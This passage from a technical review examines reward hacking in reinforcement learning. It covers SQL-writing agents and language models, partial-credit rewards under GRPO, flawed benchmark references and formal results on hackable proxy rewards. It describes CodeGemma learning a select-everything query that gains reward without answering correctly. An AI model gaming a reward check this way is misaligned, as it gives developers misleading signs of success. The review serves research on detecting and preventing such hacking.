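where dᵢ is the difference between an episode's position in time and its rank by column coverage. The shortcut is valid only when no two values are equal, but agents often select the same number of columns. If all 50 queries cover the same share, each has an average rank of 25.5, and the formula gives exactly 0.5. A program that applied it literally would report a rising trend whenever coverage was constant.

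### Alerts for an agent that had stopped learning

Munjal's main finding is that "task structure, not reward weighting, determines hacking vulnerability". Part of the evidence comes from an experiment with frozen policies. Munjal loaded the trained agent for each task, stopped it from learning, and ran it for 400 episodes under each of the four rewards. The first alert came at the same episode whichever reward was in use:

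| Task | First alert in training | First alert with a frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | None |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | None | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 150 |

This result was inevitable because the detector's statistics depend only on the queries, and a frozen agent writes the same queries whatever score they receive. Munjal acknowledges that changing the score at this stage does not alter what the policy does, but still presents the matching alerts as the key evidence for the finding. To learn how the reward affects hacking, Munjal would have to train separate agents under each reward. The weight experiment comes closest to this, but its agent had hardly learnt anything.

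The frozen runs are more useful as a test of the detector, because the policy was not changing. On Tasks 2 and 4 the detector raised eight alerts in 400 episodes, or one per 50. Each alert needs two signals. The operator signal explains one, so the other must have been a shift in row counts or a rise in column coverage, both of which are supposed to indicate change. Unless the questions came in some unusual order, these were false alarms. A real correlation above 0.4 would appear by chance in only a few windows out of a thousand. Tied column counts would explain the false alarms, but only an inspection of the detector's traces could confirm this.

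The detector is also inconsistent. On Task 1 it raised an alert during training but none for the trained agent, while on Task 3 it raised alerts only for the trained agent. Munjal takes the Task 3 alerts into account and withdraws any claim that joins are immune.

Munjal also varied the three thresholds in 27 combinations on recorded training runs for Tasks 2 and 3. The alerts never changed, which Munjal takes as evidence that the detector is stable. It may be, but the alerts could also have stayed the same because changing the thresholds could not affect them. As described, the operator signal fires only when a single operator remains, and the entropy is then zero, which is below any threshold.

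Munjal says the missing step is to compare the alerts with hacking that people have identified by hand. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had three experts label 2,156 episodes from 15 environments. The experts agreed with 78.4% of the detectors' flags, and the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes that the experts considered hacking. Unlike Munjal's detector, one of these detectors compares the proxy reward directly with the true reward.

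Clean examples matter as much as examples of hacking for testing a detector. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 labelled responses. The models wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of the clean responses. Nobody has a comparable figure for the SQL detector, so its alerts cannot show how often the agent hacked its reward.

### Pre-training on an easier task

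Munjal also tested whether an agent learns a harder task faster after training on an easier one. Starting Task 2 with the agent from Task 1 made no difference, with final composite rewards of 0.089 and 0.090. Starting Task 3 with the same agent gave an average lead of 0.014 over the first 500 episodes, which then faded. At episode 300, the pre-trained agent scored 0.171, while agents trained from scratch scored 0.157 in this comparison and 0.173 in the original Task 3 run, so the early lead is no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs.

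On Task 4, after 800 episodes, an agent that had first trained on joins reached a composite reward of 0.300, compared with 0.185 for one that started from scratch. Munjal attributes this 62% gain to a skill both tasks require, coordinating two tables through matching keys.

The gain is in the proxy reward, and Munjal gives no execution match for this run. Execution match probably improved somewhat, though, because even perfect partial credit would contribute only 0.30 to the composite reward. If partial credit stayed near its usual 0.74 on this task and exact match stayed at zero, execution match must have been about 0.16. That would make this the only learning agent in the study to score well above zero on execution match, and would put it near the rule-based agent's 0.203.

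That doesn't necessarily mean 16% of its queries were correct. A query gets half a mark for returning overlapping rows, so the agent could have had the same average if about a third of its queries returned some of the right customers among many wrong ones. Counting the full matches would show which queries were correct. The result also needs repeating, because it comes from a single comparison in which the pre-trained agent had more training in total.

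Munjal's claim of a threefold speed-up from pre-training on Task 4 is weaker. The pre-trained agent reached 0.191 at episode 100, while the agent trained from scratch took until episode 300 to reach 0.187. But the original Task 4 agent, which also started from scratch, already had 0.194 at episode 100, so the same threefold gap appears between two agents that had no pre-training.

In Munjal's companion project, 78% of a language model's outputs showed a bias towards wordiness after training on a reward model learnt from pairwise preferences. The figure was 31% with a reward that scored answers against a written list of criteria, but conciseness was one of those criteria, so shorter answers were to be expected. Munjal combines this comparison with the SQL alerts in a two-by-two table of reward type and task structure, and says that the two factors interact, but no experiment varied both. The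 table also lists Tasks 1, 2 and 4 under learnt preference rewards, although the SQL agents never trained on one.

### Why the agent may have stalled

Learning can stall even when the proxy ranks every correct answer highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy-gradient training can linger around outputs with a mediocre reward if the model initially produces them much more often than the best ones.

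In the simplest version of their model, each output y has a score, called a logit, which determines its probability π(y). Training changes the logit at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the output's reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An output must be better than average to gain, but how fast it gains also depends on how often the policy already produces it.

Suppose a mediocre query has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 20%, the correct query has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, and all other queries have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.101. The mediocre query's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.399, or about 0.08, which is almost 90 times faster than the correct query's rate of 0.001 × 0.899, or about 0.0009. The correct query therefore becomes rarer even though it has the higher reward. Once the policy produces the mediocre query nearly every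 time, the average reward approaches 0.5, the mediocre query's advantage approaches 0, and learning almost stops.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre output the lowest possible reward removes the trap. Some errors in a reward can therefore help, and the paper sorts them by their effect on learning:

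- Harmful errors give a bad output a high reward, which can lead to reward hacking, or give a common bad output a middling reward, which can cause a stall.
- Benign errors concern outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, or leave an output's reward below the starting average. Neither usually has much effect on training. The guarantee for rare outputs weakens as training goes on.
- Beneficial errors give a mediocre output less reward than it deserves, which steers the policy towards better ones.

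The usual test of a reward model measures how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one, counting all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues tried a version that ignores mistakes likely to be benign. This version was usually better at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

They also tested partial credit directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions in the same reply. One instruction might be to start with a verb, for example. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.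 There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded.

Munjal's environment could produce such a trap, because queries with the right table and the wrong condition are common and earn some reward, while fully correct queries are very rare. But nobody has tested this explanation on the SQL agent, and it fits only some of the results. A trapped agent should first become good at earning partial credit and then get stuck, as may have happened to a small degree on Task 3. On Task 2, however, the agent's partial credit hardly rose above the random agent's. The proof also assumes a single question, a policy much simpler than a neural network, and exact knowledge of the gradient, which REINFORCE only estimates from individual attempts.

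Other explanations are at least as plausible. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), learning is slow when the starting policy's outputs all earn similar rewards, and most of the SQL agent's early queries were bad in much the same way. The agent also started without any knowledge of English or SQL, so 1,500 attempts may have been too few. A record of its queries would help show whether the agent was trapped or undertrained, since a trapped agent should repeat a few mediocre queries while an undertrained one should still be trying many.

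If the trap is real, training without partial credit from the start would probably not help, because the agent would almost never earn a reward. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on language models with the same problem. Those models did better when training began with partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward than when the reward was all-or-nothing throughout.

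## Language models trained to write SQL

Munjal's agent started with no knowledge of English or SQL and almost never wrote a correct query. Language models start with both, so training can optimise them much further for the same kinds of reward. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) trained two models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, each with about seven billion parameters, on 2,961 questions about athletes and their medals. They supplied the right answers but no reference queries. A query that failed to run scored −100. One that ran scored 1 point, plus up to 100 for the overlap between its result and the right answer, plus 1,000 if the result was exactly right.

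The table shows how each model did on 578 test questions before and after training. Kulkarni and Srikumar call the first measure an exact-match score, but it compares answers rather than the text of the queries, so it corresponds to a full execution match in Munjal's study.

| Model | Correct answers | Failed queries |
|---|---|---|
| SQLCoder | 31.49% → 49.83% | 25.43% → 14.71% |
| CodeGemma | 49.48% → 49.65% | 11.07% → 4.50% |

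SQLCoder answered 106 more questions correctly but had only 62 fewer failed queries, so it learnt more than how to avoid errors. It improved almost as much on tables whose facts the researchers had altered, which means it was not simply recalling medal results.

CodeGemma had 38 fewer failures and one more correct answer. By these figures, its average reward on the test questions barely rose, from about 535 to 543, mostly because it incurred the −100 penalty less often.

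### A query worth 101 points

Kulkarni and Srikumar noticed reward hacking while CodeGemma was training. One question concerned the city in which the athlete Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals, which was Kuala Lumpur. CodeGemma wrote a query of this form (the join conditions are left out here):

```sql
SELECT *
FROM medal JOIN format JOIN tournament JOIN athlete
WHERE athlete.name = 'Shevon Jemie Lai'
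```

CodeGemma's query links each medal to an event format, a tournament and an athlete, keeps the medals that belong to this athlete, and returns every column. A correct query would count the medals in each city and keep only the city with the most. CodeGemma's query does neither, but Kuala Lumpur appears somewhere in its long result.

The query earned 101 points, which must be 1 for running and the full 100 for overlap. The overlap score therefore seems to have checked only whether the result contained the right answer, with no deduction for extra content. A Jaccard index would have given far fewer points, because it divides the overlap by everything in either result. CodeGemma could reuse the query for other questions by changing the athlete's name. Training kept reinforcing this habit in CodeGemma, but SQLCoder did not develop it.

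The test results show little sign that models often answered this way. A model that did would have an overlap score well above its share of correct answers, but for CodeGemma the difference was 0.73 percentage points both before and after training. Kulkarni and Srikumar kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of 282 questions, which may have excluded versions that answered this way more often. They give one example of such a query and don't report how many there were. The example shows that training can reward such a query, but they did not measure any decline in the true objective.

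### Why a bonus of 1,000 may not help

A correct answer earned almost eleven times as much as the query that returned everything, which looks like a strong incentive to answer correctly. But the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), largely discards the size of such differences. REINFORCE, as Munjal used it, compares each reward with a second network's estimate. GRPO instead generates several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

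Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the group's standard deviation.

Kulkarni and Srikumar used groups of two. If r₁ is the higher reward, it exceeds the average by (r₁ − r₂)/2, and the standard deviation is (r₁ − r₂)/√2. The margin cancels, leaving advantages of 1/√2 and −1/√2, or about 0.71 and −0.71. (Some programs define the standard deviation slightly differently and get 1 and −1.)

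| Better query | Worse query | Margin | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1,101) | Returns everything (101) | 1,000 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Returns everything (101) | Runs, no overlap (1) | 100 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Runs, no overlap (1) | Fails (−100) | 101 | 0.71 and −0.71 |

A bonus of 1 would therefore have had the same effect as a bonus of 1,000. When neither query in a pair is correct, partial credit affects training as strongly as a correct answer would.

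Suppose that, for some question, 10% of the model's queries are correct, 20% return everything, and 70% run but return nothing that overlaps with the correct result. If GRPO draws pairs at random, the query that returns everything beats its partner 70% of the time and loses 10% of the time. Its average advantage is 0.71 × (0.7 − 0.1), or about 0.42, so training makes it more likely. The correct query has a higher average advantage, 0.64, but the model produces it only half as often. The more common query can therefore gain probability faster, as in the trap that Shang and colleagues describe.

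The bonus would matter if the method did not divide by σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the average. Under Dr. GRPO, returning everything would gain 50 points against a query with no overlap and lose 500 against a correct one, for an average of 0.7 × 50 − 0.1 × 500 = −15. Training would therefore discourage the hack, with the same model and rewards. No choice of bonus helps on questions where the model never finds the correct query, because the hack is never compared with a better query.

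Larger groups are only a partial remedy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight answers in which seven get equal rewards and one gets slightly more. However small its lead, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single correct answer would get alongside seven failures. But a larger group is more likely to include a correct answer. If 10% of the model's queries are correct, a group of two includes at least one correct query 19% of the time, a group of eight 57% and a group of sixteen 81%. When a correct query is present, the size of the bonus does matter. With one correct query, one that returns everything and six without overlap, the advantages are about 2.46, −0.13 and −0.39 respectively.

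Kulkarni and Srikumar did not report tests of other bonuses or group sizes, so this explanation of CodeGemma's behaviour is unconfirmed. They also chose each pair by beam search, which looks for the most probable queries instead of drawing at random. That probably made the problem worse, because a rare correct query would seldom be in the pair.

### Partial credit or none

Developers disagree about whether to keep partial credit. Two teams took opposite sides in 2025. Both used GRPO to train models on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases.

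*Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) argues that execution match alone gives too little guidance, because a nearly correct query scores zero, the same as an entirely wrong one. It adds scores for running without an error, using the same tables and columns as the reference query, sharing pairs of adjacent words with it, and following the required output format. A language model also grades the queries that return wrong results.

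They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different combinations of these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on BIRD's 1,534 development questions.

| Reward | Execution match |
|---|---|
| No further training | 58.73% |
| Execution match only | 62.32% |
| + running without an error | 62.84% |
| + tables and columns | 63.10% |
| + word pairs | 63.75% |
| All rewards | 64.01% |

Partial credit added 1.69 points, or 26 questions, to the score from execution match alone. Luck could account for some of this modest gain, since there is only one figure per combination. Adding the word-pair reward raised the measured overlap in word pairs with the reference by 3.92 points, but accuracy by only 0.65.

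Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no incorrect query can score higher than a correct one. Execution match has a weight of 3, the language model's grade 2 and every other score 1. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong query that the grader rates highly could get almost 4 points from the grade and the two similarity scores, while a correct query with very different wording might get little more than 3. Correct queries are therefore guaranteed to rank first only if they also receive the grader's points automatically.

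Even a reliable guarantee of this kind would not prevent CodeGemma's hack. Kulkarni and Srikumar's reward placed every correct answer at least 1,000 points above every wrong one, but the problem was how it ranked wrong queries against each other. When a group has no correct answer, only that ranking matters.

In *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed almost all partial credit from the reward: a query scores 1 if its result matches the reference, 0.1 if it runs but the result doesn't match, and 0 otherwise. They argue that elaborate rewards invite reward hacking, and report that finer-grained versions made their models "lazy", optimising for easy short-term rewards instead of correct queries. They give no figures for those trials. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.83% on BIRD's test set, the best result for a single model at the time. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*,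 a 2026 survey, reports that a Databricks model trained with similarly simple rewards later reached 73.56%.

Yao and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly, using the same 14-billion-parameter starting model and only BIRD's training data. They report 66.49% on the development questions for their reward and 64.21% for *Reasoning-SQL*. The second figure is a mistake, because the *Reasoning-SQL* paper gives 64.21% as the score of a model without this training, prompted with examples of the trained model's reasoning. The trained model scored 65.31%, which cuts the lead from 2.3 points to 1.2. The teams also filtered their training data differently, and Pourreza and colleagues used another language model to pick out the relevant tables and columns. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer either reward on BIRD, though the simple reward leads more clearly on Spider,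 another benchmark, by almost six points.

A third team, Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), tested several rewards under the same conditions in *Think2SQL*. They designed a partial reward that combines the share of the correct values that a query finds, the share of its returned values that are correct, and a comparison of row counts. The second component would have removed most of the credit that CodeGemma's query received. One version also gives at least 0.1 to any query that runs and follows the output format. The results on BIRD with a four-billion-parameter model were as follows.

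| Reward | Execution match |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0% |
| Execution match | 54.5% |
| Partial credit | 55.8% |
| Yao and colleagues' reward | 56.3% |
| Partial credit with the 0.1 minimum | 59.6% |

At 14 billion parameters, the version with the minimum fell behind plain execution match. Papicchio and colleagues suggest that the larger model was able to exploit the minimum, but they show no hacked queries.

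Model size might also matter because of the group calculation. A weak model often produces groups with no correct query. Under execution match alone, every query in such a group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it, so partial credit helps. A stronger model finds correct queries more often and benefits less from partial credit. The pattern is not consistent, however, since the best eight-billion-parameter model, trained on execution match, scored 58.8%, slightly below the four-billion-parameter model with partial credit. Each result also comes from a single training run.

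### When the reference answer is wrong

A reward without partial credit is still a proxy, because execution match depends on the reference query and the data in one database. If the reference query returns no rows, any query that returns nothing earns the full reward, including one with a condition that is always false. Yao and colleagues removed about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training questions because their queries returned no rows or were slow to run.

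References that return the wrong rows are harder to find. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, and the experts found errors in 52.1% of the reference queries. One question was how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. The reference query used a threshold of 10 likes and counted tweets instead of users, so a model that answered correctly would usually have earned no reward.

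Models trained on such data learn its mistakes. BIRD's reference queries often omit `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, where the question requires it. A model trained on the uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that needed it. The model was learning to reproduce a consistent error in the reference answers, whereas CodeGemma's hack exploited a loophole. On a test with the same faults, this would have looked like progress.

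Zhu and colleagues corrected the data and used it in a training method called ReViSQL. The language model Qwen3-235B-A22B was 11% and 16% more accurate on two test sets, also checked by experts, when trained on the corrected data rather than the original. Correcting the data took at least two human experts for every question, because an AI reviewer found only 24.5% of the errors, although 90.6% of those it flagged were real.

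### Right results from wrong queries

Even with a correct reference, a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (2026), a blog post from the AI company whose service ReViSQL ran on, gives an example. The task is to find the average amount a customer spends per book order. The reference adds up the prices in each order and averages the totals. A model's query averaged the prices of individual books and earned full marks because each of this customer's orders contained only one book. If the customer had placed one order for books costing 10 and 20 and another for a book costing 30, the right answer would be 30, but the model's query would return 20.

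To measure how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues used VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. In a 300-step trial training run with Kimi-K2.6, VeriEQL found such a database for an average of 32.8% of the queries that had earned full marks. This share did not fall as the model improved.

The 32.8% rate is not directly comparable with the 5% and 7% that Zhong, Liu and their colleagues found for single-database checks. Those figures are the share of deliberately altered queries that passed, whereas 32.8% is the share of passing queries that were not equivalent to the reference. VeriEQL also fails a query if its result differs from the reference's on any conceivable database, however unrealistic. The rate may therefore overstate how many queries would mislead a user, although training reinforced every non-equivalent query that passed.

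ReViSQL responds by lowering the reward for these queries. With its published settings, the main part of the reward is

- 0 if the result differs from the reference's result;
- 1 if the results match and VeriEQL finds no difference or cannot decide;
- 0.8 if the results match but VeriEQL finds a database on which they differ.

The penalty is small because VeriEQL sometimes fails, for instance on window functions. How much it helps depends on the other queries in the group. If every query matches the reference's result, execution match alone gives no training signal, whereas the penalty favours the queries that VeriEQL has not refuted. If the only alternatives to a wrong query score zero, and training divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does, the wrong query gets the same advantage with a reward of 0.8 as it would with the unpenalised reward of 1.

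A second change concerns the background facts that BIRD supplies with its questions, such as that "sodium-free" means a sodium value of exactly 0. In one case the model used "less than 5" instead. ReViSQL requires the model to restate each fact as a condition on the query and check the finished query against it, and deducts 0.1 if it does not. In small trials, the model had ignored a supplied fact in 8 of 33 failures without this rule and in 1 of 23 with it. The deduction depends only on whether the model writes the restatement and the check, so a model could in principle write them without using them, but the trials suggest that this one did use them.

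Kimi-K2.6 reached 88.55% on an expert-checked test set after training on the corrected data, and 91.37% with both changes to the reward. Taking the most common result among 16 attempts raised the score to 92.97%, about level with the human score of 92.96%, which comes from a different BIRD test set. Thinking Machines notes that the usual evaluation compares results the same way as the usual reward. The higher score therefore can't show whether the model now writes fewer queries that are right only by coincidence. Counting those queries again with VeriEQL at the end of training would show whether it does.

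### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Some flaws in a query never affect the result, whatever the database contains. Nair and colleagues give the example of a query that counts female students but unnecessarily joins a table of courses. It returns the right number, though it may be slower and may break if someone reorganises the database. This is not an error if the true objective is only a correct answer, but it matters to a developer who also wants queries that run quickly and are easy to maintain.

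Their theorem, which explained why exact match could not guide Munjal's agent, also applies to execution match. If a reward is insensitive to an error, queries with and without the error both earn the overall average reward, μ, so both have an average advantage of zero when μ is the baseline. GRPO uses the average of a small group as its baseline, which is less exact, but any inaccuracy affects both kinds of query equally.

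Nair and colleagues checked this in a simulation without a language model. The simulated policy has two adjustable quantities, the probability of a predicate error (an error in a condition) and the probability of a join error. They start at 0.30 and 0.20 respectively. Each training step applies GRPO to 16 groups of eight queries. Predicate errors change the query's result 90% of the time. When join errors never changed the result, training on execution match left their rate at 0.20.

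When 30% of join errors changed the result, the rate fell to 0.054 after 500 steps. This is probably too optimistic for real models. The simulation decides at random whether each join error changes the result, so the policy can avoid the errors that do only by making fewer join errors overall. A language model could learn to avoid joins that give wrong results in its training databases and keep making errors that happen to be harmless there. Averaging book prices instead of order totals would be one such error, and it would cause wrong answers as soon as the data changed.

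The proposed remedy is to add automatic error detectors to the reward. In the simulation, half of the reward came from execution match, a quarter from a detector for predicate errors and a quarter from a detector for join errors. When 30% of join errors changed the result, the join-error rate fell to 0.021 after 500 steps with perfect detectors, and to 0.033 with detectors that flagged 20% of sound queries and missed 10% of errors.

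Nair and colleagues did not train a language model on this reward, which reintroduces partial credit. If the detectors were accurate, they would flag nothing in a query with no joins or conditions, so it would earn 0.5 even if its result was wrong. A nearly correct query with one faulty join would earn 0.25, so in a group without a correct answer, training would favour the simpler query. The full proposal has more detectors, including one for abnormal results, which might catch the most obvious cases.

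## When a proxy can be proved safe or unsafe in small decision problems

A language model training to write SQL could learn too many policies to list. In a decision problem with only a few situations and actions, mathematicians can describe all the policies at once and prove whether raising a proxy reward could ever lower the true reward. It almost always could, but whether training actually lowers the true reward depends on the structure of the problem as well as on the proxy.

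### Policies as points on a map

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

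Skalse and colleagues analyse a process with two states and two actions, which can be pictured as a robot in a house with an attic and a kitchen. At each step, the robot either cleans the room it is in or walks to the other one. It is equally likely to start in either room. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so the reward at each step counts half as much as the reward at the step before.

The visit frequency of action a in state s is

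F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the policy takes action a in state s at step t).

The robot's frequencies add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If it settles in the attic, its frequency for cleaning the attic is 2 when it starts there and 1 when it starts in the kitchen, because it spends the first step walking. The average is 1.5.

To get a policy's expected return, multiply each frequency by the matching reward and add up the results:

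J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

This formula is linear, so if a policy's frequencies lie halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs. Suppose the owner gives one point for each step of cleaning, in either room, and none for walking. If x is the frequency of cleaning the attic and y is the frequency of cleaning the kitchen, the true return is x + y. The table compares this with the return under a proxy that gives 3.5 points for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the kitchen. It covers the robot's four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given room.

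| Policy | x | y | True return, x + y | Proxy return, 3.5x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean whichever room it starts in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Settle in the attic | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| Settle in the kitchen | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Walk back and forth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a plot of x and y, these policies are the corners of a four-sided region, and policies that act partly at random fill the rest of it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in larger problems too, the possible frequencies always form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. It has (number of states) × (number of actions − 1) dimensions, which is two for the robot. For any reward, at least one of the best policies is at a corner.

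### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

The robot's proxy is hackable because it ranks settling in the attic above cleaning whichever room the robot starts in, while the true reward ranks these two policies in the opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues treat two kinds of unhackable proxy as uninteresting. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. They prove that no other unhackable proxy exists if the available policies include an open set. The policies meet this condition if, for at least one of them, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is also available.

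On the robot's map, two lines pass through the point for any policy inside the region. One joins policies with the same true return, and the other joins policies with the same proxy return. Both are straight because returns are linear. If the lines cross, they form four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher than at the point while the true return is lower. An open set containing the point also contains every policy close enough to it, so some available policy lies in that wedge and the two rewards are hackable.

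To avoid this, the two lines must coincide and both returns must increase towards the same side. Because returns are linear, all other lines of equal return are parallel to these, so rewards that agree around one point agree everywhere. The same argument works in larger problems, with higher-dimensional planes in place of lines. The harder part of the formal proof is showing that small changes in action probabilities can move the frequencies in every direction the region allows.

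The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted to those whose return is within some small margin of the best, or to those that are almost deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set.

### Safe proxies for a finite set of policies

If the robot can use only its four deterministic policies, an imperfect proxy can be safe. A proxy that gives w points for the attic and 1 for the kitchen never contradicts the true reward as long as w is between ½ and 2. At w = 2, settling in the attic ties with cleaning whichever room the robot starts in, at 3 points each. Above 2, the proxy reverses their true order.

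Skalse and colleagues prove that such proxies exist for finite sets of policies in general. They gradually change the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first point at which a preference between two policies becomes a tie. No preference has reversed by then, so the reward at that point is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

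The gradual change must not pass through a trivial reward. The original theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the frequencies must also not all lie on one straight line. Suppose the robot always cleans when it is in the attic, and can choose only between leaving the kitchen never, half the time or always. These three policies lie on one edge of the map. Any reward must rise along that edge, fall along it or stay constant, so every proxy is either trivial, equivalent to the true reward or the exact reverse of it. The correction is small, since few realistic sets of policies are this limited.

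Even a proxy that is safe for the four policies stops being safe once the robot can act slightly at random. With w = 2, a robot that cleans whichever room it is in but walks off on 5% of steps has x = y = 0.95. Its proxy return is 2.85, below the 3 for settling in the attic, but its true return is 1.9, above the attic's 1.5.

It is also not obvious which simplifications are safe for deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues return to their robot, which can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that ignores only the kitchen is safe, unlike one that counts only the attic. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, rewarding them equally is also safe. Raising the kitchen's value to 3 makes equal rewards hackable, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

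### What the theorem does not claim

Training on a hackable proxy can lower the true reward, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will. With w = 1.5, the two-room proxy is hackable over the set of all policies, but the policy that maximises it is to clean whichever room the robot starts in, which is also the best policy for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a tiny disagreement like a large one, and it counts excellent policies with a low proxy return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability follows from the theorem, but the proxy with w = 1.5 shows that the claim about safety does not. Their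 advice to validate a trained policy before deploying it is sound either way.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is less strict. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than some reference policy. If the reference is a robot that acts at random, with a true return of 1, even the proxy with w = 3.5 is not hackable, because maximising it gives a true return of 1.5.

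Another option is to ignore disagreements smaller than some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for agents that have the right reward but an imperfect model of how the environment responds to their actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1%, and the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11. Then one policy can never score more than one point higher than another in the model while scoring more than one point lower in the real environment.

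A similar argument works for imperfect rewards. If the proxy is within δ of the true reward at every step, any policy's proxy return is within δ/(1 − γ) of its true return. So if one policy beats another by more than that amount under the proxy, it cannot lose by more than that amount under the true reward. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that amount is 0.5. This guarantee is hard to establish because the proxy has to be accurate for every action in every state, including those nobody has tried.

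### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy does harm in small problems. They calculated the policies directly instead of training agents by trial and error, which removed the noise that obscured Munjal's results. They varied the optimisation pressure by including a bonus for acting randomly, on top of the proxy reward. The best policy is almost random when the bonus is very large, and approaches the one that maximises the proxy as the bonus shrinks to zero. A second way of setting the pressure gave similar results.

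They rescaled each reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. The drop is then

(highest true return at any pressure) − (true return at full pressure).

Their test problems were branching trees, processes with random transitions and up to 512 states, and grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, some with a cliff that the agent could slip over. For each problem they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

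Over-optimisation is therefore common in these problems but far from inevitable. The exact share is a poor guide to real systems, because engineers design their proxies to resemble the goal, whereas these proxies were random blends. The share also includes every drop, however small. When Karwowski and colleagues varied the number of states in further tests, the average drop was only about 0.02 to 0.03.

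### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Every reward has a direction on the map in which its return increases fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, a step in the proxy's direction raises both returns until the policy reaches the edge of the region, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. From there the policy can only move along the edge, where the proxy return can still rise but the true return may fall.

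With the proxy 3.5x + y, the robot starts with a random policy and follows the path of steepest ascent, which gains the most proxy return per unit of distance. Distance here is the straight-line distance between two lists of all four frequencies, two for cleaning and two for walking.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
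| Reaches the edge | 1.25 | 0.5 | 4.875 | 1.75 |
| Maximises the proxy | 1.5 | 0 | 5.25 | 1.5 |

On the way to the edge, the robot learns not to leave the attic and to leave the kitchen on only a third of its steps there instead of half. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by leaving the kitchen more often. Along this edge, each extra unit of attic cleaning means two fewer units of kitchen cleaning, because the robot wastes steps on walking. This raises the proxy return, which weights attic cleaning 3.5 times as heavily as kitchen cleaning, but lowers the true return. On Karwowski and colleagues' scale, where the best policy scores 1 instead of 2, the true return drops by 0.125.

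When w is between 1 and 2, the robot reaches the same edge but then turns the other way, towards the policy that is best for the owner, and the true return rises throughout. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is about 24° at w = 2 and about 37° at w = 3.5.

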